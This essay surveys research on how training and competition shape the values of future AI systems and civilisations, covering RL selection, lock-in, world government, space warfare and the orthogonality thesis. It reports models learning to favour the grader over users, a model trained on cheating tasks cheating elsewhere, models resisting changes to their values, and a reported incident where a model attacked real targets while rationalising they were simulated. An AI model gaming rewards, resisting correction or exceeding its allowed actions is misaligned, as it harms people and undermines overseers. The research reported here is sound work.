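AI developers can observe selection in their own models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This can spread traits that the developers may not have intended or even noticed. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across many of them, such as finding out what the grader rewards and doing that.

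Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 tasks. If they are split evenly among ten kinds, a trick that works for only one kind can help with 100 of them. If all 1,000 are different, it can help with only one. A habit of working out what the grader wants can help with every task, however varied they are. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier and simpler model, shows that this habit can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the tasks are varied enough.

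Biologists use the Price equation to describe how the average level of a trait, z, changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w is the number of offspring each individual has, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between parents and their offspring. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change during transmission. If half a population lies, and liars have 1.1 offspring each while honest people have 1, selection raises the share of liars to 52.4% in one generation. If about 5% of the liars' children grow up honest, and no honest person's child becomes a liar, the second term cancels the first.

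*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The equation accurately described how features of the model's internal activity changed. Whether a feature was correlated with high or low scores at the start was associated with the direction in which it later moved, though not with exactly how far. A trait can spread without causing success, because the equation depends only on whether the two are correlated. So good values could spread even if they brought no advantage themselves, as long as successful agents happened to hold them.

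The evidence that models learn to seek the grader's approval is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Selection may favour this trait without making it common in every model.

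A model that seeks reward in every task resembles a locust in one respect, since both pursue whatever helps them win almost anywhere. But a developer can change which behaviour wins. OpenAI trained models on realistic conversations, rewarding honesty, fairness and concern for human welfare. These models did better than comparable ones on over 80% of more than 50 tests of good behaviour. Developers can reward good methods as well as good results, as participants suggested in a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*. Rival civilisations have no developer to change which behaviour wins, unless one of them becomes powerful enough to set the rules.

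Agents might be able to compete ruthlessly and still be kind the rest of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks too, but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that a grader would score its answers, and made the grader easy to see, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. People might also be able to set aside their scruples only while competing, as long as competition didn't take up their whole lives.

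## Whether competition can be ended, and at what price

Good values put their holders at little disadvantage when competition is mild, and at none once it ends. People who fear what competition will do to the future could therefore try to end it, or weaken it enough for someone to choose the future instead. Assadi describes three ways this could happen. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Many separate powers could agree to avoid those practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. He finds it difficult to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of these.

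### Three ways to stop competing

Max Weber defined a government as a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within its territory. A world government would have that monopoly everywhere, so nobody could escape its rules by moving abroad. Countries might create one gradually by handing power to international bodies. At present, those bodies can make only weak threats. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't send troops.

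A world government could also come from conquest, if one country's economy pulled far enough ahead. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The same growth relative to the rest of the world would take it to about 75%, though that might be enough for conquest.

The main doubt is whether a world government would ever form and last. The largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the time that the Earth can still support complex life.

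Competitors can sometimes keep an agreement without a government to enforce it. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences and drawing lots for fishing spots. Each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries similarly agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

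Agreements are harder to keep when they change who is strong. Suppose two countries both believe that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60–40 and avoid the losses of war. But the larger share would strengthen the favoured country, which could then come back and demand the rest. Each side could leave money with a third party as security, or they could jointly build robots to enforce the treaty. Both sides would still have to trust the robots, and Assadi gives a good reason for caution. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for checking nuclear warheads that looked harmless but secretly cheated. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Future technology might make it easier to verify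 promises, but also easier to deceive.

Strong defences could protect a civilisation from competition without an agreement to end it. Farmers displaced foragers across the continents, but they could not reach some remote islands until ships improved. This may be why the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life. Nobody knows whether the most advanced technology would protect a whole civilisation in the same way. Even if it would, people might have to compete hard until they were safe, and give up some of their present comforts to do so.

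### A lower bound

Assadi turns his three conditions into a minimum probability. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no estimates, so the figures here are illustrative. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 0.6, the chance that coordination would then fail at 0.6, and the chance that defence would then be too weak at 0.5. The product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, so this person should think an evolutionary future at least 18% likely. The probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. If there were also a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover came first, the minimum would fall to 14.4%.

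Each probability has to assume that the earlier failures have happened. A world too suspicious to form a government would probably find treaties difficult too. Increasing the chance that coordination fails from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the minimum to 24%.

Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the danger. The formula requires a little less confidence than that, since being about 79% confident at each step brings the minimum below 1%. But the last judgement is demanding, because it means being 79% sure that defence would be strong in a world where government and coordination had both failed.

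The formula also assumes that competition would change the future's direction if nothing stopped it. Someone who agrees with Christiano that competition need not change the mix of values much should question this. If an evolutionary future were only 70% likely when all three conditions were absent, the 18% would become 12.6%.

### Why local control may fail

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers two ways to protect people who value conscious and enjoyable lives. Society could prevent fitter agents without such values from arising, or change the conditions so that those agents were no longer fitter.

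He thinks prevention would fail. Minds would keep changing after they were copied, and there is no decent way to remove the people alive now who would happily copy themselves without limit. Only a society that banned experimentation and never changed could prevent new variants altogether, and few people would want to live in one.

That leaves changing what evolution rewards, for example through Bostrom's tax on outsourcing. One country could do this within its borders, but selection would then act between countries and favour those without the tax. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could impose the tax without being outcompeted.

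Bostrom's singleton could be a permanent alliance, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or even a moral code that almost everyone followed and enforced. A strong enough treaty among all the powers would therefore count, so two of Assadi's routes could lead to a singleton. Defence dominance is a real alternative to a singleton, because a country that nobody could invade could keep an expensive policy even if its neighbours outgrew it. Those neighbours would still be able to claim anything that nobody owned yet before it could.

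A singleton wouldn't have to remove every agent with different values. Suppose unconscious robots raised the world's wealth from 100 units to 1,000 and took 800 of them. Conscious people would own only a fifth of the total, but twice as much as before. Bostrom would restrict such agents only where they reduced what was left for everyone else.

Distant colonies would be harder to govern. Bostrom suggests giving colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, and delaying settlement until engineers could do this reliably. The plan assumes someone knows how to make a mind keep a desire for millions of years.

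### How values could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to end competition. An institution that did this would need to keep a record of its aims, find staff who stayed loyal to them, and survive attack.

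Writing is a poor way to preserve an aim because later readers can't question the writers. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI could learn a constitution and its purpose in great detail, and a government could store copies of the AI in many places. If a new kind of case came up centuries later, officials could start one of the stored copies, explain the facts and ask for a ruling.

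The AIs that did the daily work would have to keep learning, which might change their values. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, test them in simulations, or have several copies decide separately and follow the majority. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. A very cautious institution could also forbid new technology or philosophy, so that its AIs never encountered an argument that might change their values.

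Watching the population would be affordable. In 2022, renting a computer perhaps as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. If the price fell to 10 cents an hour, giving everyone on Earth a round-the-clock AI watcher would cost about $7 trillion a year, less than a tenth of what the world now produces. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests much less surveillance might be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

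All this requires developers to be able to give an AI the aims they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would find this easier, because it could work slowly and ban competing systems. If developers spread powerful AI before solving the problem, the aims that lasted might be ones nobody intended.

The same work warns against overestimating the importance of immortality, citing an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most rulers evidently lose power for other reasons, so loyal machine soldiers and officials would probably do more to keep a regime in power than a cure for old age would.

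Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by William MacAskill, adds that if most new minds were artificial, a future ruler could have them designed to like the regime, and so might not need to watch anybody. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi similarly expects that whoever lives in the future will probably find its arrangements reasonable. Their approval would therefore be weak evidence that those arrangements were good.

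MacAskill also argues that a government could become permanent in stages. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would cover more than 10,000 years, but if each had a 10% chance of failure, only about 35% of regimes would survive all ten. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at each stage, about 81% would survive, and nearly all of those would last indefinitely. The argument depends on rulers reducing their risks quickly, which may be why MacAskill emphasizes AI so much.

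He thinks lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely within our lifetimes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one way they might begin. If AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain a large enough lead to disarm every other military power and become a world government in practice. A private company is less likely to do this, because its own government could take it over first. Whether any project could do it depends on how fast AI improves itself, how long the improvement continues and how much of it happens inside one project, and nobody yet knows any of these.

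### Whether space favours defenders

People could keep what they had without a world government if star systems were easy to defend. The original division of space might then last indefinitely, changed only by trade and gifts. Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders would probably have the advantage in wars between galaxies, though he says he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details. Robert Wiblin concludes from this argument that civilisations would probably keep whichever galaxies they were first to settle.

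Distance is a serious problem for attackers. A laser beam could cross the space between galaxies and strike without warning, but nobody could correct its aim during the millions of years it traveled, so it would be useful mainly against fixed targets. Invaders would also have to stop when they arrived. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), points out that they would have to carry fuel for braking and use still more energy to accelerate that fuel at the start.

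According to the relativistic rocket equation, a ship with exhaust speed u that needs to stop from speed v must begin braking with [(1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)]^(c/2u) times its final mass, where c is the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light, with exhaust at 10%, that is 19^5, or about 2.5 million tonnes for every tonne that arrives. With a perfect engine that used light as its exhaust, it would be about 4.4 tonnes. Peaceful settlers have to brake too, but they can send very small probes to places where nobody will attack them.

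An attacker who only wants to destroy things doesn't need to slow down on arrival. A projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light arrives soon after the light that reveals it. Defenders who could first detect it one light-hour away would have 400 seconds after seeing it, and those who could detect it a light-year away would have about forty days. Defenders could also spread out into billions of small habitats, so that no single strike did much damage. Spreading out would make conquest difficult, but it might not stop an attacker who was willing to destroy the habitats instead of capturing them.

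The physics of braking is a good reason to expect defenders to have an advantage between galaxies, but a poor basis for certainty about weapons a million years from now. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's physics, accepts that his conclusion may be right but argues that several steps in his argument are wrong. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering habitats behind a very large black hole, but the review says its gravity would focus light instead of blocking it. Another critic objected that the argument imagines a galaxy-wide civilisation with only the weapons people could think of in the 2020s. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence would win.

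The argument applies even less to wars within the solar system, where distances are short. Nautilus points out that Earth's gravity would speed up any meteors an enemy launched at it, and expresses the hope that the prospect of such damage would deter everyone from war in space. Deterrence works only on enemies who mind the damage. People would have to get through this more dangerous period before they could benefit from the distances between galaxies.

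Defence dominance could also make the early competition worse, because settlers who could keep whatever they reached first would have a strong reason to race, as in Hanson's model. Countries could avoid the race by agreeing on how to divide space before anyone set out, but strong defences were supposed to make that kind of agreement unnecessary.

### Meeting other civilisations

A singleton can end competition only within its reach. Assadi leaves other civilisations out of his model, but he notes Finnveden's point that the problem would return whenever two civilisations met. One might have spent a billion years limiting its own growth while the other had grown as fast as it could.

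A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether such restraint would leave us to lose to alien locusts. Carlsmith agreed that it could, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are close enough for us to meet. MacAskill is less sure that we are alone. He thinks that if intelligent life disappeared from Earth for good, aliens would have about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe.

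Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect any first sighting of outsiders to be billions of years away. They also cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will cut each small group of galaxies off from the rest. A single power that controlled one of these groups by then would never face an outsider again.

How much a civilisation would lose through restraint before then depends on weapons. If both civilisations had discovered nearly everything useful and defence was easy, the slower one would have less territory but could keep it. If attack was easy, its size and industry might decide whether it survived. A ruler who had halted technology to keep values from changing would be in the worst position, because the aliens might have weapons that the ruler had stopped anyone on Earth from inventing.

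### Tyranny, stagnation and permanent mistakes

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a worldwide totalitarian state, unlike past dictatorships, would have no freer neighbours to make it look bad. It could also stop developing without falling behind anyone, and might prefer to, since refusing all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. MacAskill adds that people who seize such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so their rule could be much worse than an average person's. Bostrom ends his case for a singleton by warning that one might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

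Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. Suppose, again only for illustration, that unrestrained competition would lead to a future worth 30 points out of 100, a good world government to one worth 80, and a tyranny to one worth 0. Creating a world government would be a good bet if the chance of tyranny was below 62.5%. If the tyrant tortured people on a huge scale, making that future worth −100, the chance would have to be below about 28%. Anyone who considers only the world government they favour will overrate the idea, because the actual one may be worse.

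A government might also do badly without being cruel. Hanson compares organisations to ageing bodies and old software, which tend to decay, and suspects that a world government with no competitors would decay too. The government might eventually collapse as a result, which would limit the damage from a tyranny but also let competition start again.

Even well-meaning rulers could lock in a mistake. One worry in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, is that people could make errors permanent before anyone can see them. Today each generation grows up with somewhat different views from its parents', and some moral progress may depend on that. If parents or governments could choose exactly what their successors value, they might lose this way of correcting themselves.

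Carlsmith describes a choice between too much control and too little. To prevent locusts from taking over, somebody might have to limit who could create new minds, reproduce, build weapons or settle space. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. But too little control also has dangers, including weapons that would let a small group destroy everyone. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of control over competition, at least from locusts, and he finds this frightening.

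He also doubts whether it is possible, because selection acts on companies, ideas and habits as well as on states, and no ruler could watch all of these. Assadi raises a similar problem. If competition has shaped history more than anyone's decisions have, a decision to end it may not achieve much either.

A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing all values except locust-like ones. This would be far less oppressive than controlling everything, but someone would still have to decide which values are locust-like, and a government could easily apply the label to its opponents.

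In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar say that if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, they would prefer it to be run by a coalition of democracies than by a company or a single country, so that members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. They would give each country a fixed share of the votes. Under one person, one vote, a country whose digital citizens doubled every week could, after seven weeks, outvote by 128 to 1 a neighbour that started with the same population, and competition to reproduce would return. Fixed shares would prevent this, but they could become very unfair as populations changed.

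MacAskill and Hadshar would also make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. This would leave time to correct mistakes, unless the members used those years to extend their power. Countries outside the coalition might steal the technology or attack if they expected the coalition to rule them, so MacAskill and Hadshar would offer them a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

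Lock-in would make some people's values decisive for a very long time, whether or not those values were good. An AI that could preserve a bill of rights could preserve a caste system just as accurately. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest designing institutions that can change only through chosen processes, such as voting or moral reflection. The founders would still have to decide who could vote and whose reflection counted, and most of the beings affected, including animals and people not yet born, would have no say.

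## Whether powerful agents would come to care about the good

Whoever ended competition might keep their values in force for millions of years. That would be much less worrying if powerful agents tended to adopt good values on their own, and many people think they would. When William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse showed people drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025), a surprising number of readers thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about an excellent future. They thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what was truly valuable and start to want it.

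### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reason to doubt this is the orthogonality thesis, which Land rejected. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) defends it in *The Superintelligent Will*, where intelligence means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be better than any human at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

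Bostrom thinks people underestimate the range of possible minds because they judge it by the people they know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had almost the same structure. An evolved alien would probably want food and try to avoid injury, and if it came from a social species, it might care about its reputation. A machine need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

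The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a mind could learn what was good and still have no wish to pursue it. But Bostrom's thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, because an intelligent agent might have a desire that overrode those beliefs, or might never form them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

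Capable agents also have a reason to protect their existing goals. If a machine with the goal of making paperclips changed its goal to justice, it would make fewer paperclips, so the change would be a mistake by its present standards. Bostrom lists some exceptions. For example, an agent that others didn't trust might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let them check that it had done so, in order to make deals. An amoral agent could become more honest this way, but only if it needed partners.

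### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which are likely. Similarly, people of almost any height could in principle play professional basketball, but most players are tall. The online essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* warns that readers confuse the thesis with two stronger claims: that advanced AI may well have harmful goals, and that intelligence and goals are unrelated. In an informal poll about what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. Both samples were tiny, and the wording may have affected the answers.

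The essay gives several reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice. Nearly all software engineers want machines that are safe for people, so if such machines are not much harder to build than others, most advanced machines may be safe. The easiest way to make an advanced mind might be to copy a human brain, along with its motives. Or a machine might have to develop some real sense of responsibility to understand social life well. But Bostrom thinks a goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values, which would make worthless goals more common.

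All of these possibilities are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, so predicting what powerful minds will care about requires looking at how people will make them.

### Whether understanding morality is enough

Some moral realists think a mind far cleverer than ours would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as it would see truths of physics that we have missed. The orthogonality thesis seems to rule this out only because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that Bostrom's case for the danger of AI needs two kinds of intelligence. They think the orthogonality thesis requires only skill at reaching goals, but a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence would let it ask whether its goals made sense. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI,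 orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the standard argument survives this criticism.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that being able to question a goal is different from wanting to change it. A machine that cared only about paperclips might write the best ethics paper ever published and still care only about paperclips. He makes the same point in reply to the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that moral and other kinds of learning may depend on each other, partly because psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If Railton is right, a very capable machine would probably be good at moral reasoning, but it might still not care about its conclusions.

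Heylighen objects that intelligence and values can't be fully separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to value something, but not much reason to expect them to value what is good. A spider's skills also developed to serve its needs, which include killing flies.

Dung has more difficulty with the fact that people often do change their final goals after thinking about them. He suggests that our deepest goals may be basic drives, such as the need for food and air, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers show that people can at least override such drives for a cause. He also suggests that AI systems may differ from people because training fixes their goals separately from their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward, and much the same methods can make a system good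 at earning almost any reward. Programs that play video games often find ways to collect points without playing properly, for example by going round in circles. Greater skill at earning points doesn't correct this. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with any reward they liked.

Dung also discusses a different argument, which Häggström set out in 2018. Suppose there are moral truths and a superintelligence could know them. Suppose also that moral internalism is true, meaning that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. It then seems to follow that a superintelligence would want to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned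 towards internalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

Even philosophers who hold both views should not feel safe, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists don't deny that a professor could write excellent books on ethics without feeling any pull to follow them. They say that when he writes "killing is wrong", he isn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong. They could say the same about a superintelligence that said those words and then killed everybody, which, as Dung notes, "is not comforting".

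### The preferences of AI models

Researchers can check whether AI models' preferences become more alike, or better, as the models become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models had preferences more similar to one another's and answered more consistently. The largest models showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled cases.

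Some of the models' preferences would trouble someone who took their similarity as a sign that minds converge on moral truth. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as Bostrom's argument about protecting goals predicts, but they also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models resemble each other because developers trained them on much of the same data. Shared training data could lead models to agree even where the data is wrong.

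These preferences came from hypothetical questions, and as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, stated preferences often differ from actual behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences, and the models largely agreed on which questions they would rather answer. They liked explaining concepts and tended to avoid making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions where the person asking would not welcome an honest answer, which isn't what one would expect if they were becoming devoted to truth.

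In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking abilities when some of them acted against real people outside the test. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, though according to AISI (2026) it caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes later simulations of the test. In these, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

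Mythos 5 is only roughly comparable to the professor who writes about ethics and ignores it, because during the tests it often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It may have been rationalising, or it may have reached different conclusions depending on whether it was answering a question or doing a job. Either way, its ability to recognise harm when asked did not reliably stop it from attacking.

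### Seven conditions for acting on the truth

Buhler lists seven conditions that agents would have to meet in order to do what is objectively best.

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and recognise it as true.
3. They find something that they recognise as a moral truth.
4. They accept it unconditionally, however counterintuitive it is.
5. What they have found really is the moral truth.
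6. They succeed in acting on it.
7. They stick to it for ever.

If the seven conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all seven would be 0.8^7, or about 21%. At 90% each it would be 48%, and at 50% each it would be less than 1%.

The conditions are probably not independent, because some civilisations would be better at moral thinking than others. Suppose half of all civilisations have a 98% chance of meeting each of the last five conditions, and the other half have a 62% chance. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the chance of meeting all seven rises to about 32%. Some conditions might also work against each other, which would lower that chance. For example, if the truth were very strange, the civilisations that found it might be less willing to accept it.

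The seventh condition may be stricter than necessary, because a civilisation that acted on the moral truth for a billion years and then gave it up could still have done an enormous amount of good. But Buhler also sees no reason to think that competition for space would favour the moral truth as a value.

Wei Dai replied that perhaps no civilisation can become really powerful without a general ability to do philosophy and a general willingness to act on the results. He imagined that this ability could discover all kinds of truths, including moral ones. His example was the West, which he thought became dominant partly because its philosophers helped to invent logic and science. But he was very unsure about all this, and admitted that he had little idea what doing philosophy consists of.

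Buhler said that he had not seriously considered this possibility and that it changed his mind to some extent. A powerful civilisation might well be good at finding moral truths and acting on them, if any exist. But its power doesn't make it more likely that they exist or that anyone could recognise them. He also thought Wei Dai's argument would work only if the orthogonality thesis were almost completely false. Even a civilisation that started with the right values could drift away from them without losing much of its power.

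The example of the West may even count against Wei Dai's view. One commenter pointed out that European powers committed genocide in the Americas on their way to dominating the world, and that science helped by giving them better guns and ships. People who get the science wrong also tend to find out, because the ship sinks or the gun doesn't fire, but a government that gets ethics wrong may never notice if its victims can't fight back. So a civilisation could face strong pressure to improve its science and hardly any to improve its morals, even if the same kind of thinking would help with both.

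### Whether reflection would bring people together

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires people to want whatever is best, even if it turns out to surprise them. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she cares about them, and would carry on even if she learned that something else would do more good. She is doing something good, but she doesn't have the motivation that convergence requires.

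Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but this does not show that people nearly agree about what is good, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. People whose values differ slightly can want similar things now and very different things once they are capable of much more. For example, someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds that feel constant bliss but have hardly any desires, and the second would see little value in them.

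Advanced AI could give everyone much more help with moral questions and correct many factual mistakes, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would follow its advice. If you wanted to buy your partner a birthday present, you would probably do so even if you suspected that countless years of reflection would convince you that the money should go to someone else. Similarly, politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and will help them act on it.

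People would also be much richer, and might spend more on others once they had everything they wanted for themselves. Today's billionaires, however, give away only roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Some selfish wants also have no obvious limit, even if a trillionaire might run out of things to buy on Earth. Someone could want 2,000 happy copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies than his rival.

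MacAskill and Moorhouse base their main argument on what morality might be. If moral realism is true, they expect the truth to seem strange and even alien to most people, because nothing guarantees that it matches what people already want. If moral belief motivates by itself, people could avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, everyone could learn the truth and do nothing about it, like people who agree that they ought to give more but don't.

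If moral realism is false, there is no independent moral truth for people to converge on. Under subjectivism, for example, what is good depends on someone's attitudes, perhaps those the person would have after careful reflection. But people would start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. Even two people who both ended up wanting as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences were best and what kinds of brain or computer produced them most efficiently, so each might think the other's ideal world was mostly a waste.

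### Weak points in the argument

The claim that people would avoid a motivating truth assumes they could recognize it in advance. A woman who asked an AI adviser about the best diet for her dog might end up with strong views about farm animals before she could choose not to learn about them. Once some people had learned the truth, they would have a reason to tell everyone else, and children would grow up hearing about it. Learning the truth and passing it on would be much harder under a government that controlled what its citizens could ask.

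The moral truth might also not seem alien. If the most important moral truth is that suffering is bad whoever suffers, most people already partly accept it. They might resist some of its consequences, but they wouldn't need completely new feelings to act on it. And a weak motive might be enough if a rich civilisation had to give up very little to follow the truth.

Under anti-realism, the comparison with walkers makes people's reflection look more solitary than it is. People argue, copy each other and change their minds in conversation. Someone who thinks reflecting well includes hearing other people's reasons could regard the agreement they reach together as correct by her own standards. But she would have no reason to trust an agreement that came about only through social pressure or because one idea was unusually catchy.

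The anti-realist argument also depends heavily on how much value is lost with each disagreement. Suppose two people still disagree on ten questions, and one of them thinks each disagreement removes the same fraction of the remaining value. If that fraction is 1%, she would consider the other person's ideal future about 90% as good as her own. If it is 10%, the figure falls to 35%, and if it is half, to about a thousandth. An earlier Forethought essay argued that the best futures are a very narrow target, which would mean that each disagreement removes a lot of value. People with less demanding ideals could accept a good deal of disagreement without losing much.

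MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreement among humans alone after enough reflection, which many people expect, is less plausible than either agreement that includes some AIs and aliens or no agreement even among humans. Shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to exactly the same small target. If humans do converge, it will probably be because something about the world, such as the nature of good experiences or the strength of certain arguments, leads very different minds to the same view. It would then probably lead some AIs and aliens there too. If nothing does that, humans will probably not agree with each other either.

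Someone who expected no convergence might conclude that she should gain as much power as possible. But in their example, a person with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold, and by her own standards this improves the future by only about a millionth of what she could achieve with total control. They think most people should act as though broad convergence is possible, partly because one person can do more to improve the future if it is.

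### What a minority could gain by trade

A millionaire who loves Roman coins could collect most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar, even though he owns a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most other people would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons, which is called moral trade. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob could start recycling if Annie stopped littering, and both would think the world had improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider moral trade the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value.

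In their largest example, most people would be satisfied with a pleasant, fairly familiar utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

The minority could gain this much even with little power. Suppose the majority owned 90% of every galaxy and the minority owned 10%. If the majority cared only about the Milky Way, they could trade their share of every other galaxy for the minority's share of the Milky Way. The majority would go from 90% of what they wanted to all of it, and the minority would go from 10% to nearly all.

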